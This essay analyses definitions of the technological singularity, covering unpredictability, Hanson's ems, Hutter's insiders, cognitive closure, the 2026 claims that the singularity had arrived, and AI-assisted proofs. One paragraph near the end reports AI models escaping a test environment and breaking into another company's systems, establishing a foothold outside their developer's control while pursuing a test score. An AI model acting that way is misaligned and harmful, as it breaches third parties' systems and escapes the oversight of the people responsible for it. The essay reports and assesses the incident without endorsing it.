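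For example, a weak player who can't recognise every blunder might give blunders a total probability of 2% per turn. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue then has a 55% chance of making at least one blunder, while Deep Blue may well make none. A surprising move from Deep Blue also suggests that the program has found something the player missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

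Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof rules out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions, but people could easily predict some of them. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence would have no better strategy than the one people already know, unless, as Yudkowsky notes, it could act outside the game by getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. The proof also covers only actions, not their results. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance, and he distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility.

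Predicting the result requires a different kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. We know what Kasparov is trying to do from the rules of chess. A superintelligence can plan by definition, but the definition doesn't specify its goal. If we didn't know where the friend wanted to go, we could predict from the friend's skill only that the car would probably reach that destination, wherever it was.

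A commenter under Yudkowsky's post saw nothing remarkable in this, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter is right, but the comparison also shows where such forecasts fail. A thermostat can't keep a room at 20°C if the boiler is too small for the winter, and a chess champion who starts without a queen may lose to a club player. To predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, we need to know its resources as well as its goals.

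### Bostrom's criticism of Vinge

In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Nick Bostrom (1997) objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that a singularity defined as the point where prediction becomes meaningless depends on who is predicting, and when. If he found one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely.

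Bostrom developed the criticism in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of responses that *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted. Vinge seemed to combine three ideas: an almost vertical rise in technological progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. If the first two happened without the third, would there have been no singularity, or would Vinge have been wrong about what a singularity is like? Bostrom calls this a purely verbal question, but one that people need to settle so that they don't talk past each other. He thinks it unfortunate that some people treat unpredictability as a defining feature, because doing so creates "a mental block".

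He also points out that the claim is strong, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not merely limited. If it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. This consequence is a reason to hope that the claim is false, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

Bostrom offers predictions as evidence. He expects a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His most ambitious proposal is the *track hypothesis*. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and its creators could influence those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and work out which state of the world would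 maximize each one. The future would settle into one of those states.

Predicting a superintelligence's goals from its creators' values works only if the creators succeed in passing those values on. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, but thought that only a serious mistake would produce one. His later book *Superintelligence* is largely about how hard such mistakes are to avoid. If they are likely, a forecaster's list of possible goals has to include ones that nobody holds, and it may become too long to be useful.

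Even knowing the right value might not tell us much about the future. Bostrom asks what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like, and the answer may be hard to compute. He adds that we might be unable to imagine how living there would feel. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still predict a good deal of what they would do.

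### Limits that apply to any mind

Some forecasts don't depend on knowing a superintelligence's goal. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor to the 1998 collection, suggests starting with what the laws of physics exclude. If special relativity is correct, a signal that travelled faster than light could carry messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without inventing the technology or finding new physics.

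These exclusions are reliable, but we can infer little from them about how anyone will live. Nielsen himself wasn't sure how much people could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

We may be able to predict more about agents that compete. Hutter imagines a society of software agents competing for computing resources. Agents that want more resources will tend to get them and spread, so eventually most of the population will want them, whatever the first agents wanted. Bostrom similarly expects economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing agents. But both forecasts require several independent agents. Bostrom suspects there might be only one, and Hutter sets aside worlds with a single inhabitant or very tight regulation.

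The remaining constraint is that very different goals often require the same means. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might expect a superintelligence to gather energy and materials even if we didn't know its final goal. Yampolskiy goes too far when he writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, because an agent whose only goal was to switch itself off would have little need for energy or materials.

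### Hanson's *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, who also contributed to the 1998 collection, wrote that the view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he tried to describe one of those possibilities in detail.

The book assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. Employers can copy the resulting minds, or "ems", so they mostly use copies of a few hundred very productive people. Competition among copies pushes wages down to about the cost of running an em. A typical em does office work, thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a person and lives in one of a few extremely dense cities. It may create a copy of itself that works for a few hours and then ends. The economy doubles every month or so, and the whole era may last only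 a year or two in calendar time.

One objection is that the minds Hanson describes are still human. Ems have human memories and motives, which is why he can apply ordinary economics and sociology to them. In Vinge's terms they are only weakly superhuman, so the book can't show that anyone could describe minds that differ from ours in kind.

But it does show that a world can change beyond recognition and still be describable. Hanson's starting assumption now looks doubtful, because AI has so far advanced through language models instead of brain scans, but we can understand a description even if it turns out to be false.

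### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter asks whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds, the *insiders*, whose computers keep getting faster. Ordinary humans, the *outsiders*, watch from the physical world.

If the extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world equally, including its inhabitants, they notice no change in their own lives. The first ten doublings of the speed explosion take 20 years by their clocks but less than four years in the physical world. The inhabitants then run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, so one day outside lasts 2.8 of their years. If they can observe the physical world, they see it slow almost to a halt.

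The extra computing power could instead create more insiders, each as fast as before. The society might then make more inventions per year, but no individual would become more intelligent. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

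What the outsiders see depends on how the insiders increase their computing power. If the insiders turn more and more matter into computers, the outsiders may have to compete with them for resources and eventually flee. If the insiders only make a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, the outsiders can at first record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but later their recording equipment can't keep up.

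Hutter also suspects that the activity would look more and more like noise to outsiders. Insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory. Any pattern left in a message allows further compression, so a fully compressed message has no visible pattern and looks random. If insiders notice nothing and outsiders see only noise, it is unclear in what sense intelligence has exploded. Hutter compares this to the question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it.

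He answers that there would certainly be a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He says we can make further progress only by clarifying what intelligence is, and recommends the universal measure he developed with Legg. That measure ignores speed, so a uniform speed-up leaves every insider's score unchanged, and there is no intelligence explosion for the insiders to notice.

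The result is different when the agents speed up and their surroundings don't. Hutter points out that such agents can think longer between events, so they should make better decisions. This would apply to any society that has to deal with the physical world, since ore, crops and human customers don't speed up with its computers.

Hutter is less convincing when he concludes that insiders would not experience an intelligence explosion even if there was one. His conclusion holds if only the speed or number of minds changes. If the minds themselves improved, insiders could detect it by retrying old problems or by comparing themselves with a saved copy of one of them. They might find that a problem nobody could once solve had become trivial.

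The argument about noise has a similar gap. A compressed film looks random as it travels along a cable, but it still plays on a screen at the other end. Outsiders who couldn't understand the insiders' messages could still give the insiders an unsolved engineering problem and test whether the answer worked. Hutter expects intelligent interaction to become impossible after a brief period because human brains have limited capacity. But for insiders running at 1,024 times human speed, waiting ten minutes for a human reply would feel like waiting about a week. That would be tedious but possible, and they could leave a slower program to deal with people. They might lack the motive to communicate, but they would still be able to.

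If the virtual society had no effect on the physical world, outsiders might see only noise. Human affairs would then go on as before, so this wouldn't be a singularity either.

### Could some thoughts be closed to us?

Even if we can judge a mind by its results, we might not be able to understand it, as Vinge's comparison with animals suggests. A goldfish can't predict our laws or our mathematics, and no amount of explanation would help it understand them.

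Hanson replied in 1998 that the important difference is between minds that can think abstractly, as people can, and minds that can't, such as those of goldfish. He saw little reason to doubt that any new concepts required to understand superior minds could be explained to us.

Another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* supported this view with the computer science result that a person with enough paper and time can follow the steps of any program. By this argument, the difference between us and a superior mind would be like the difference between a small computer and a large one, not between a computer and a wristwatch. But a person can follow the steps without understanding them. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand, for example, might still not know why it sacrificed its queen.

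In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that some things are beyond human understanding. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey may grasp properties that a rat can't, and humans may grasp properties that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason why other minds couldn't, in the same way, grasp properties that humans can't.

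McGinn's own example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We can't observe it by looking inward, which shows us only our experiences, or by examining a brain, where we find cells but no experiences. Scientists often infer things they can't observe, but McGinn thinks inferences from observations of the brain lead only to more physical properties of the same kind. He concludes that the property exists and is natural, but that we can't grasp it.

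This shows that closure is a coherent possibility, but it's hard to show that any particular thing is closed to us. People solved many problems only after centuries of failed attempts. The people with the air conditioner lacked facts that a patient teacher could have supplied.

Roden objects that the idea of fixed limits assumes a fixed human nature. He draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued jointly with Chalmers that part of a person's thinking can take place outside the head, as when someone does a long calculation on paper. If so, better tools can extend what people can think. But Hutter points out that in a brain with ever more powerful additions, only the artificial part would undergo an intelligence explosion, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. Tools might therefore enable some descendant of ours to understand a superintelligence, but not people as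 they are now.

Even if our minds were completely closed to something, we could still talk about it. McGinn can't grasp the property he proposes, but he can refer to it as whatever links the brain to consciousness, and he can argue about whether it exists.

### Facts that no language could state

There is a simple mathematical argument that some facts are inexpressible. English sentences have finite length and use a finite alphabet, so we could in principle put them all in one numbered list. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers. There are therefore more facts about individual real numbers than sentences to state them.

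This would be a trivial definition of the singularity, since the world already contains such facts. It may not even show that they are inexpressible. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber allows speakers to use their surroundings to express facts. An ancient Greek had no word for the taste of coffee, but after drinking some could say that another drink "tastes like this". Likewise, someone holding a rod of exactly the right length could talk about "this length", even if no description picked out the number.

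Hofweber also argues that the statement "some fact is inexpressible" is self-refuting. On his view, it sums up a list of possibilities stated in our own language: either the fact that snow is white is inexpressible, or the fact that grass is green is, and so on. But each item on the list expresses the fact that it describes as inexpressible, so every item is false, and so is the original statement. The argument is valid if "some fact" works this way. Someone who believes in inexpressible facts will answer that "some fact" covers all facts, including any missing from the list.

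Donald Davidson had earlier attacked the idea of a completely alien way of thinking in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He identifies such a way of thinking with a language that we can't translate into our own. To believe in one, we would have to think that its sentences were largely true but untranslatable. Davidson argues that we can't understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, we explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is already a translation of the sentence.

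He thinks partial failures of translation don't help either. To interpret speakers at all, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our standards. Otherwise we couldn't tell whether they disagreed with us about snow or were talking about something else. So we can make sense of local differences only if we agree about most other things.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. A philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding would be wrong, because adults understand scientific theories and mathematical proofs that these people never could. We might be in the same position relative to some other mind. This is a strong objection to treating the limits of our language as the limits of reality, though it doesn't show that we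 are in that position.

Roden's later work raises a different problem for Davidson. If every thinker must be interpretable, we need to know by whom. If humans must be able to interpret every thinker, the requirement assumes that no thinker is too strange for us, which is the point in dispute. If any possible interpreter will do, including other posthumans, the requirement excludes hardly anything. In his 2010 paper, Roden also rejects the view that nothing exists except as an object for some subject. The universe had a history before there were any subjects. But we can now state many facts about that history, so the existence of facts before language doesn't show that there are facts language can't express.

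Davidson is more persuasive about evidence than about what can exist. If we couldn't translate any of a machine's signals, we would have little reason to attribute particular thoughts to it. But we could still learn from its behaviour that it was powerful and good at getting results, as we could with the alien machine and its cables.

### What a definition can use

A useful definition of the singularity can't rely on inexpressibility. If one inexpressible fact were enough, the singularity might already have happened, since Cantor's argument gives us reason to think such facts already exist. If every important fact about the later world had to be inexpressible, the definition would tell us nothing about that world. Nobody could check whether the definition had been met either, because failing to find words for a fact doesn't prove that there aren't any.

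Incomprehensibility is easier to test if we apply it to particular decisions. Human experts could study a system's records and explanations for a year, then try to apply the same reasoning to a new case. If they failed for most of the decisions that governed the economy, we would have good evidence that they could not understand the system. But a definition of the singularity that required incomprehensibility would exclude Hanson's em economy and any superintelligence that transformed the world and explained its decisions clearly.

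A definition of the singularity can include unpredictability if it applies only to actions. For example, it could require that superhuman minds run most of the economy through decisions that the best human forecasters can't foresee. Forecasting tournaments could test whether forecasters can foresee those decisions. But like Vinge's prediction horizon, this condition adds little to a definition that already requires superhuman minds. It is harmless as long as the definition also specifies what the decisions bring about, such as an economy in which nobody needs human labour.

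## Can the word separate an explosion from fast progress, or should it be dropped?

An economy in which nobody needs human labour would be easy to recognise. But in 2026, several heads of technology companies applied the word "singularity" to a world in which people still went to work and ran the companies. If a singularity can happen while so much stays the same, it's unclear how it differs from fast progress, and some critics would rather drop the word.

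### The claims of arrival

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious claim when he said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*. He described current progress with AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. Three days later, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

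ABC News took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. He had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. As Ord points out, a loop in which people still do part of the work can fizzle, so its existence doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

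Ulam described the singularity as a point past which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue. If a singularity can also be "gentle", we need some other way to distinguish it from a decade of fast technological progress.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denied that AI had reached the threshold. He doubted that Altman believed it had, because Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The inference is fair if Altman meant an explosion driven by automated research, but he may have meant something weaker. Yampolskiy replied, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

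The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions himself, including growth beyond human control, an age of abundance, a merger of people with AI, an unforeseeable future and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He concluded that none of them fitted.

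Some of his evidence is better than the rest. He pointed out that companies that had cut staff because of AI were hiring again, which counts against abundance but not against a speed-up in AI research. He used a list of ten tasks to assess Good's machine. AI would have to match the best humans at all ten, and he counted no more than two that it could do. The list includes Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, so his count may be out of date after the mathematical results of November, but one more success would not bring it close to ten.

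Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone would notice the moment of the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing it to falling into a black hole, where a person glides over the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return, while "everything still seems the same as before". Vinge's readers usually think of the horizon as a limit on what people outside can see, but Bostrom uses it to mean a point of no return, and we might pass such a point even though everyone had seen it coming.

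If Bostrom is right, we can't tell whether the singularity has begun from how normal daily life seems or how excited the industry is. Someone would have to specify what people can no longer undo and then test it, for example by checking whether they could still switch the systems off. Marcus thinks they could. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and did not claim that we had crossed the horizon. His reason was that current systems don't keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

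The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that feeling we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. He thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

His argument also applies to the "foothills". Hills are foothills only if there are mountains behind them, so Hassabis's phrase contains a forecast. Marcus called it "safer" than what Musk and Altman had said. It is, because hardly anything that happened in 2026 could refute it, but for the same reason we can't learn much about 2026 from it.

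Release dates show how easily a fast period can look like an explosion. According to Shivam, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Its next frontier model followed 186 days later, and the one after that came after only 73 days. Each gap is about 0.4 times as long as the one before, which is the pattern of hyperbolic growth. If this pattern had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead, the gap in 2026 averaged about 60 days. Companies also choose version numbers partly for marketing, so shorter gaps don't necessarily mean that the models were improving faster.

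### The mathematical results of November

The most impressive new evidence came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

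Two days later, Musk wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He had already announced the singularity in July.

There is good reason to think the proof is correct. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check every step of an argument. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then they had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis itself and not some similar claim, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Sutherland's early checks, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also found that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms,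 with no extra assumptions.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Researchers at Anthropic soon cut it to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked that version. By 22 November, his unfinished account of the ideas behind it was 265 pages long (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for a solution. The proof is a real example of something people can state and verify before they can follow it, but the shorter versions suggest they may follow it in time.

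The proof was also a joint effort. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him saying that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

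The mathematician Nestor Guillen, quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, saw this exchange as AI working "more like a tool". That undersells it, because although a calculator is also faster than its user, the user understands arithmetic.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, answered Musk by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The two men may have disagreed only about the word "superintelligent". Musk was prepared to apply it to a system for an extraordinary feat in one field, while LeCun also expected competence at ordinary tasks. LeCun is right by Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in practically every field.

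On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. This means roughly that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently by adding and multiplying. It is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science.

These proofs are less well established than Alpöge's. Three independent programs accepted Anthropic's version, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no documented evidence of a full check by human mathematicians. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic said so when it published. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques,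 and Varun Kanade of Oxford, who said that proving P ≠ NP would still need new methods.

Some discoveries, such as a theorem about prime numbers, don't make the next AI system better. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) therefore relies on a loop in which AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. Its best example is matrix multiplication, the operation on which modern AI uses most of its computing power. In October, OpenAI released a proof that two large tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, can be multiplied in roughly *n*²·²⁵ steps, down from the previous record of about *n*²·³⁷. Independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it.

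With 10,000 rows, the lower exponent alone would reduce the number of steps about threefold. But each method has its own overheads, and those of the earlier record-holders were so large that programmers never used those methods. Root.cz warns that the new method's practical benefit depends on how well it runs on real hardware.

OpenAI also claimed in November to have proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent in the model of computation it used. If so, nobody can lower the exponent further in that model, whereas an intelligence explosion needs a long series of improvements. Bauschard is right that the loop exists, but his example doesn't show that it is strong enough to cause an explosion.

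### Five definitions and one set of facts

The table applies the main kinds of definition to the world of early December 2026.

| Definition | Status of the present | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cognitive capacity | A beginning at most | AI systems design their successors better than the best human laboratory could, for several generations in a row |
| Growth curve | Neither | World output doubles within a few years, and then again in less time |
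| Prediction horizon | Neither | Minds that surpass people and their institutions decide most major events |
| Disconnection | Neither | Machines maintain and replace their own power stations, mines and factories for years without human help |
| Research speed-up | A beginning | AI makes AI progress at least ten times as fast as it would otherwise be |

None of them counts the present as a singularity, though that depends on where the thresholds are set. By Axios's very loose definition, Altman was right in July, but he would also have been right some years earlier.

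The research speed-up is the strongest case for calling the present a beginning, because AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and there is some outside evidence of a twofold acceleration. But if the speed-up levels off at three times the old pace, historians will have no reason to call 2026 the start of an explosion. The table's entry for the research speed-up is therefore provisional, unlike an entry of "neither".

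The same applies to cognitive capacity, but Good's argument also requires a particular capacity, skill at designing machines. Claude contributed to a proof that no human had found in 167 years, so it is already superhuman at some mathematics on any reasonable scale, but that is a different skill. Shivam reports that on one open-ended problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

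The prediction horizon is easy to misapply because experts were plainly surprised. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told the news agency AFP, "I really did not see this coming at all." Yet according to Yudkowsky, whom Bauschard cites, people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Surprise in one field is also not enough, or Szabo's stock market would count. Some of Vinge's early symptoms have appeared, such as machines taking over higher levels of work, but he listed them as signs that the singularity was coming.

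In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The attack looks at first like a disconnection, and the author James Barrat concluded that AI had already "slipped from our control". A forensic report counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the models had established a foothold outside OpenAI's systems.

But the models still ran on computers that people own, power and repair, as an escaped computer worm does. They were still trying to score well on the test OpenAI had given them. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, said a genuine singularity would involve AI "setting its own goals and intents and the ability to self-sustain". His second condition is close to Roden's, and nothing in the attack met it.

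Growth-curve definitions most clearly imply that no explosion has occurred. World output has not started doubling every few months, and Epoch's index has shown no further acceleration since 2024. Someone who defines the singularity by output can therefore accept every mathematical result of November and still deny that there has been an explosion.

### The case for dropping the word

A trilemma that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2023 is the strongest argument for dropping the word altogether. It is directed at people who believe that a singularity will probably happen soon and that we should act now to make it go well. Their central concept must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense:

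- In the literal sense, a singularity is an artefact of mathematics, found in equations but probably never in nature.
- In the metaphorical sense, the available data don't favour the hypothesis over its rivals.
- If the concept makes no sense, neither do the claims that depend on it.

According to this argument, researchers should stop looking for the right definition and work on real problems. The argument is consistent with machines becoming more intelligent than people.

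One of its examples of a literal singularity is water going down a drain. A simple formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre. Under this formula, water one centimetre from the centre moves ten times as fast as water ten centimetres away, and the speed at the centre is infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the formula must fail there.

This is correct, but real water does speed up as it nears the drain, so the formula is roughly right for much of the approach even though it is wrong at the centre. A defender of the singularity can likewise give up the infinity and keep the steep rise, as Chalmers did. Under the trilemma, a defender who does this can no longer claim the literal sense. That classification is fair, but the defender loses very little, since hardly anyone believed in the infinity and the steep rise is the part that would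 change people's lives.

Taken literally, "singularity" means that some quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. This meaning is precise, and we can be almost certain that no such event will happen. That is a reason to reject the prediction, but it doesn't show that the word is empty.

The objection to the metaphorical sense builds on Modis's point that exponential and logistic curves can fit the same data. The trilemma makes the stronger claim that logistic growth is a natural law and that nobody has a good reason to exempt technology from it. Even if this is right, a ceiling on growth need not prevent a transformation.

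The more important problem is that data can count against a forecast without counting against a definition. Demographers disagree about whether anyone will live to 130 this century, and present figures on the very old can't settle it, but everyone knows what living to 130 means. A definition that requires world output to double ten times within a decade is just as clear, whether or not that ever happens. The objection also assumes that the metaphorical sense has some content, because an empty hypothesis couldn't be an alternative to logistic growth as an explanation of the data.

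It also applies to only one school. In the trilemma, the main argument for a metaphorical singularity is that technology has long been accelerating and will continue to. That describes Kurzweil's argument well. Good's argument is 40 years older than Kurzweil's book and doesn't use a trend line. Chalmers asks whether each machine can design a better one, and Roden needs neither acceleration nor greater intelligence. Their definitions would be unaffected even if all past technological growth proved to be logistic.

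The objection is much stronger against the 2026 announcements that we are in the singularity, because a claim about the present needs present evidence. The early part of an exponential curve looks much like the early part of a logistic one, so someone living through that period can define an explosion but can't know from the curve that one is under way.

The remaining possibility is that the word is nonsense. According to the trilemma, claims containing a nonsensical term can't be falsified and are therefore pseudoscience. But the philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to separate science from everything else, not as a test of meaning. Everyone understands the claim that there is life on some other planet, even though no finite search could refute it.

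Sceptics rarely treat the word as nonsense. Marcus went through several definitions and argued that each failed to fit the facts, which he could do only because he understood them. The charge of nonsense is fair when someone announces a singularity without saying what would count as one, but the fault is then in the announcement, and a definition would fix it.

A more practical complaint, and a harder one to answer, is that the word can mean whatever the speaker chooses. The trilemma compares Hanson, who counts the rise of farming as a singularity, to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who uses words this way. Why not just say "an overwhelming departure from prior trends"? Giving an old word a technical meaning is fine when everyone uses the same one, as physicists do with "work". But "singularity" has so many technical meanings that a speaker can switch between them whenever an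 objection comes up. If Marcus points out that there is no abundance, the speaker can say that the word means self-improvement. If Russell points out that people still do most of the research, the speaker can say it means that the future has become hard to predict.

### Eden's common core

One way to stop this is to find something that all the meanings share. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports on several years of conferences and on the collection of essays from which Thorstad took his three-part definition. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who was one of its editors, concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century have three characteristics:

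- *Superintelligence*. Some minds become so much more intelligent than ours that IQ scores no longer mean anything for them.
- *Acceleration*. Some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows at an increasing rate.
- *Discontinuity*. Human history reaches a turning point, which might take hours or decades.

Requiring acceleration, superintelligence and a turning point in history makes the word harder to misuse. In November, Musk went directly from superintelligence to the singularity. Under Eden's definition, someone who accepted that Claude was superintelligent would still have to show that history had reached a turning point. Fast progress alone meets only the acceleration requirement, which supports Yampolskiy's reply to Altman.

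The definition doesn't cover everything people have called a singularity. Hanson's shift to farming involved no superintelligence, and Roden's disconnection might involve neither superintelligence nor acceleration. Eden could answer that farming lies outside the period he discusses and that Roden never claimed to define the singularity. This is reasonable, but anyone can defend a common core by calling the exceptions careless, so the defence may depend too much on the word "careful".

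Each part also repeats an earlier problem. If acceleration in any quantity counts, whether there is acceleration can depend on the choice of scale. A "turning point" is as vague as Ulam's "human affairs, as we know them".

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson shows why the last part matters. He compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by how much energy flows through each kilogram per second, and finds that this figure has risen faster and faster. He also expects superintelligence to emerge, but argues that on a cosmic scale there is no reason to think this step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems".

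Chaisson and a believer in the singularity could therefore agree about every event of the next century and still disagree about whether those events were important enough to count as a singularity. The definition can avoid this by requiring a turning point for people, measured by something like work or political power. The birth of galaxies is then irrelevant, and historians could compare the change with the Industrial Revolution.

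Eden also found that writers use the word for two very different events. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease and ageing. He blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion in the debate. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made a similar complaint to Live Science about the claims of 2026, which he thinks deliberately exploit older hopes of uploading human minds.

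The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because superintelligent machines might cure diseases and superintelligent people might start wars. But the shared core doesn't specify who becomes superintelligent, so we can't infer from it alone whether people would still be in charge afterwards.

### Replacing the term

Another way to stop the shifting is to use a different term. In their 2012 chapter of the same collection, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set "singularity" aside and kept "intelligence explosion". The older term has the advantage of naming a process and its cause, so growth from cheaper energy doesn't count. People can also use it without predicting that human affairs will change beyond recognition. Chan and colleagues have since given it a threshold, though "years into months" is a loose one.

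The same two problems still arise in defining an intelligence explosion. A tool that shortens training by 1% would satisfy a loose definition, while a strict one requires a unit of intelligence that nobody has.

The trilemma would also return for "intelligence explosion." Nobody expects a literal explosion, and the data don't settle whether a metaphorical one will happen, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about computing power from the same companies and years. If that were a good reason to drop a term, researchers would have to drop "intelligence explosion" as well and find a new name for something their data can neither confirm nor rule out.

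"Intelligence explosion" also can't fully replace "singularity", because an intelligence explosion and a transformation of human affairs could each happen without the other. People who want to discuss the transformation still need a word for it. "Research speed-up" or "recursive self-improvement" is better for reporting what AI systems did last month, because the reader can ask how large the speed-up was or how much of the process still depended on people.

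A new term can also become as vague as the old one. By November 2026, public debate was turning to "superintelligence". On the day Musk declared it had arrived, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", but he expected future models, not present ones, to automate AI research and improve themselves. President Trump, meanwhile, was using "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain to readers that Wang wasn't using the word in Trump's sense.
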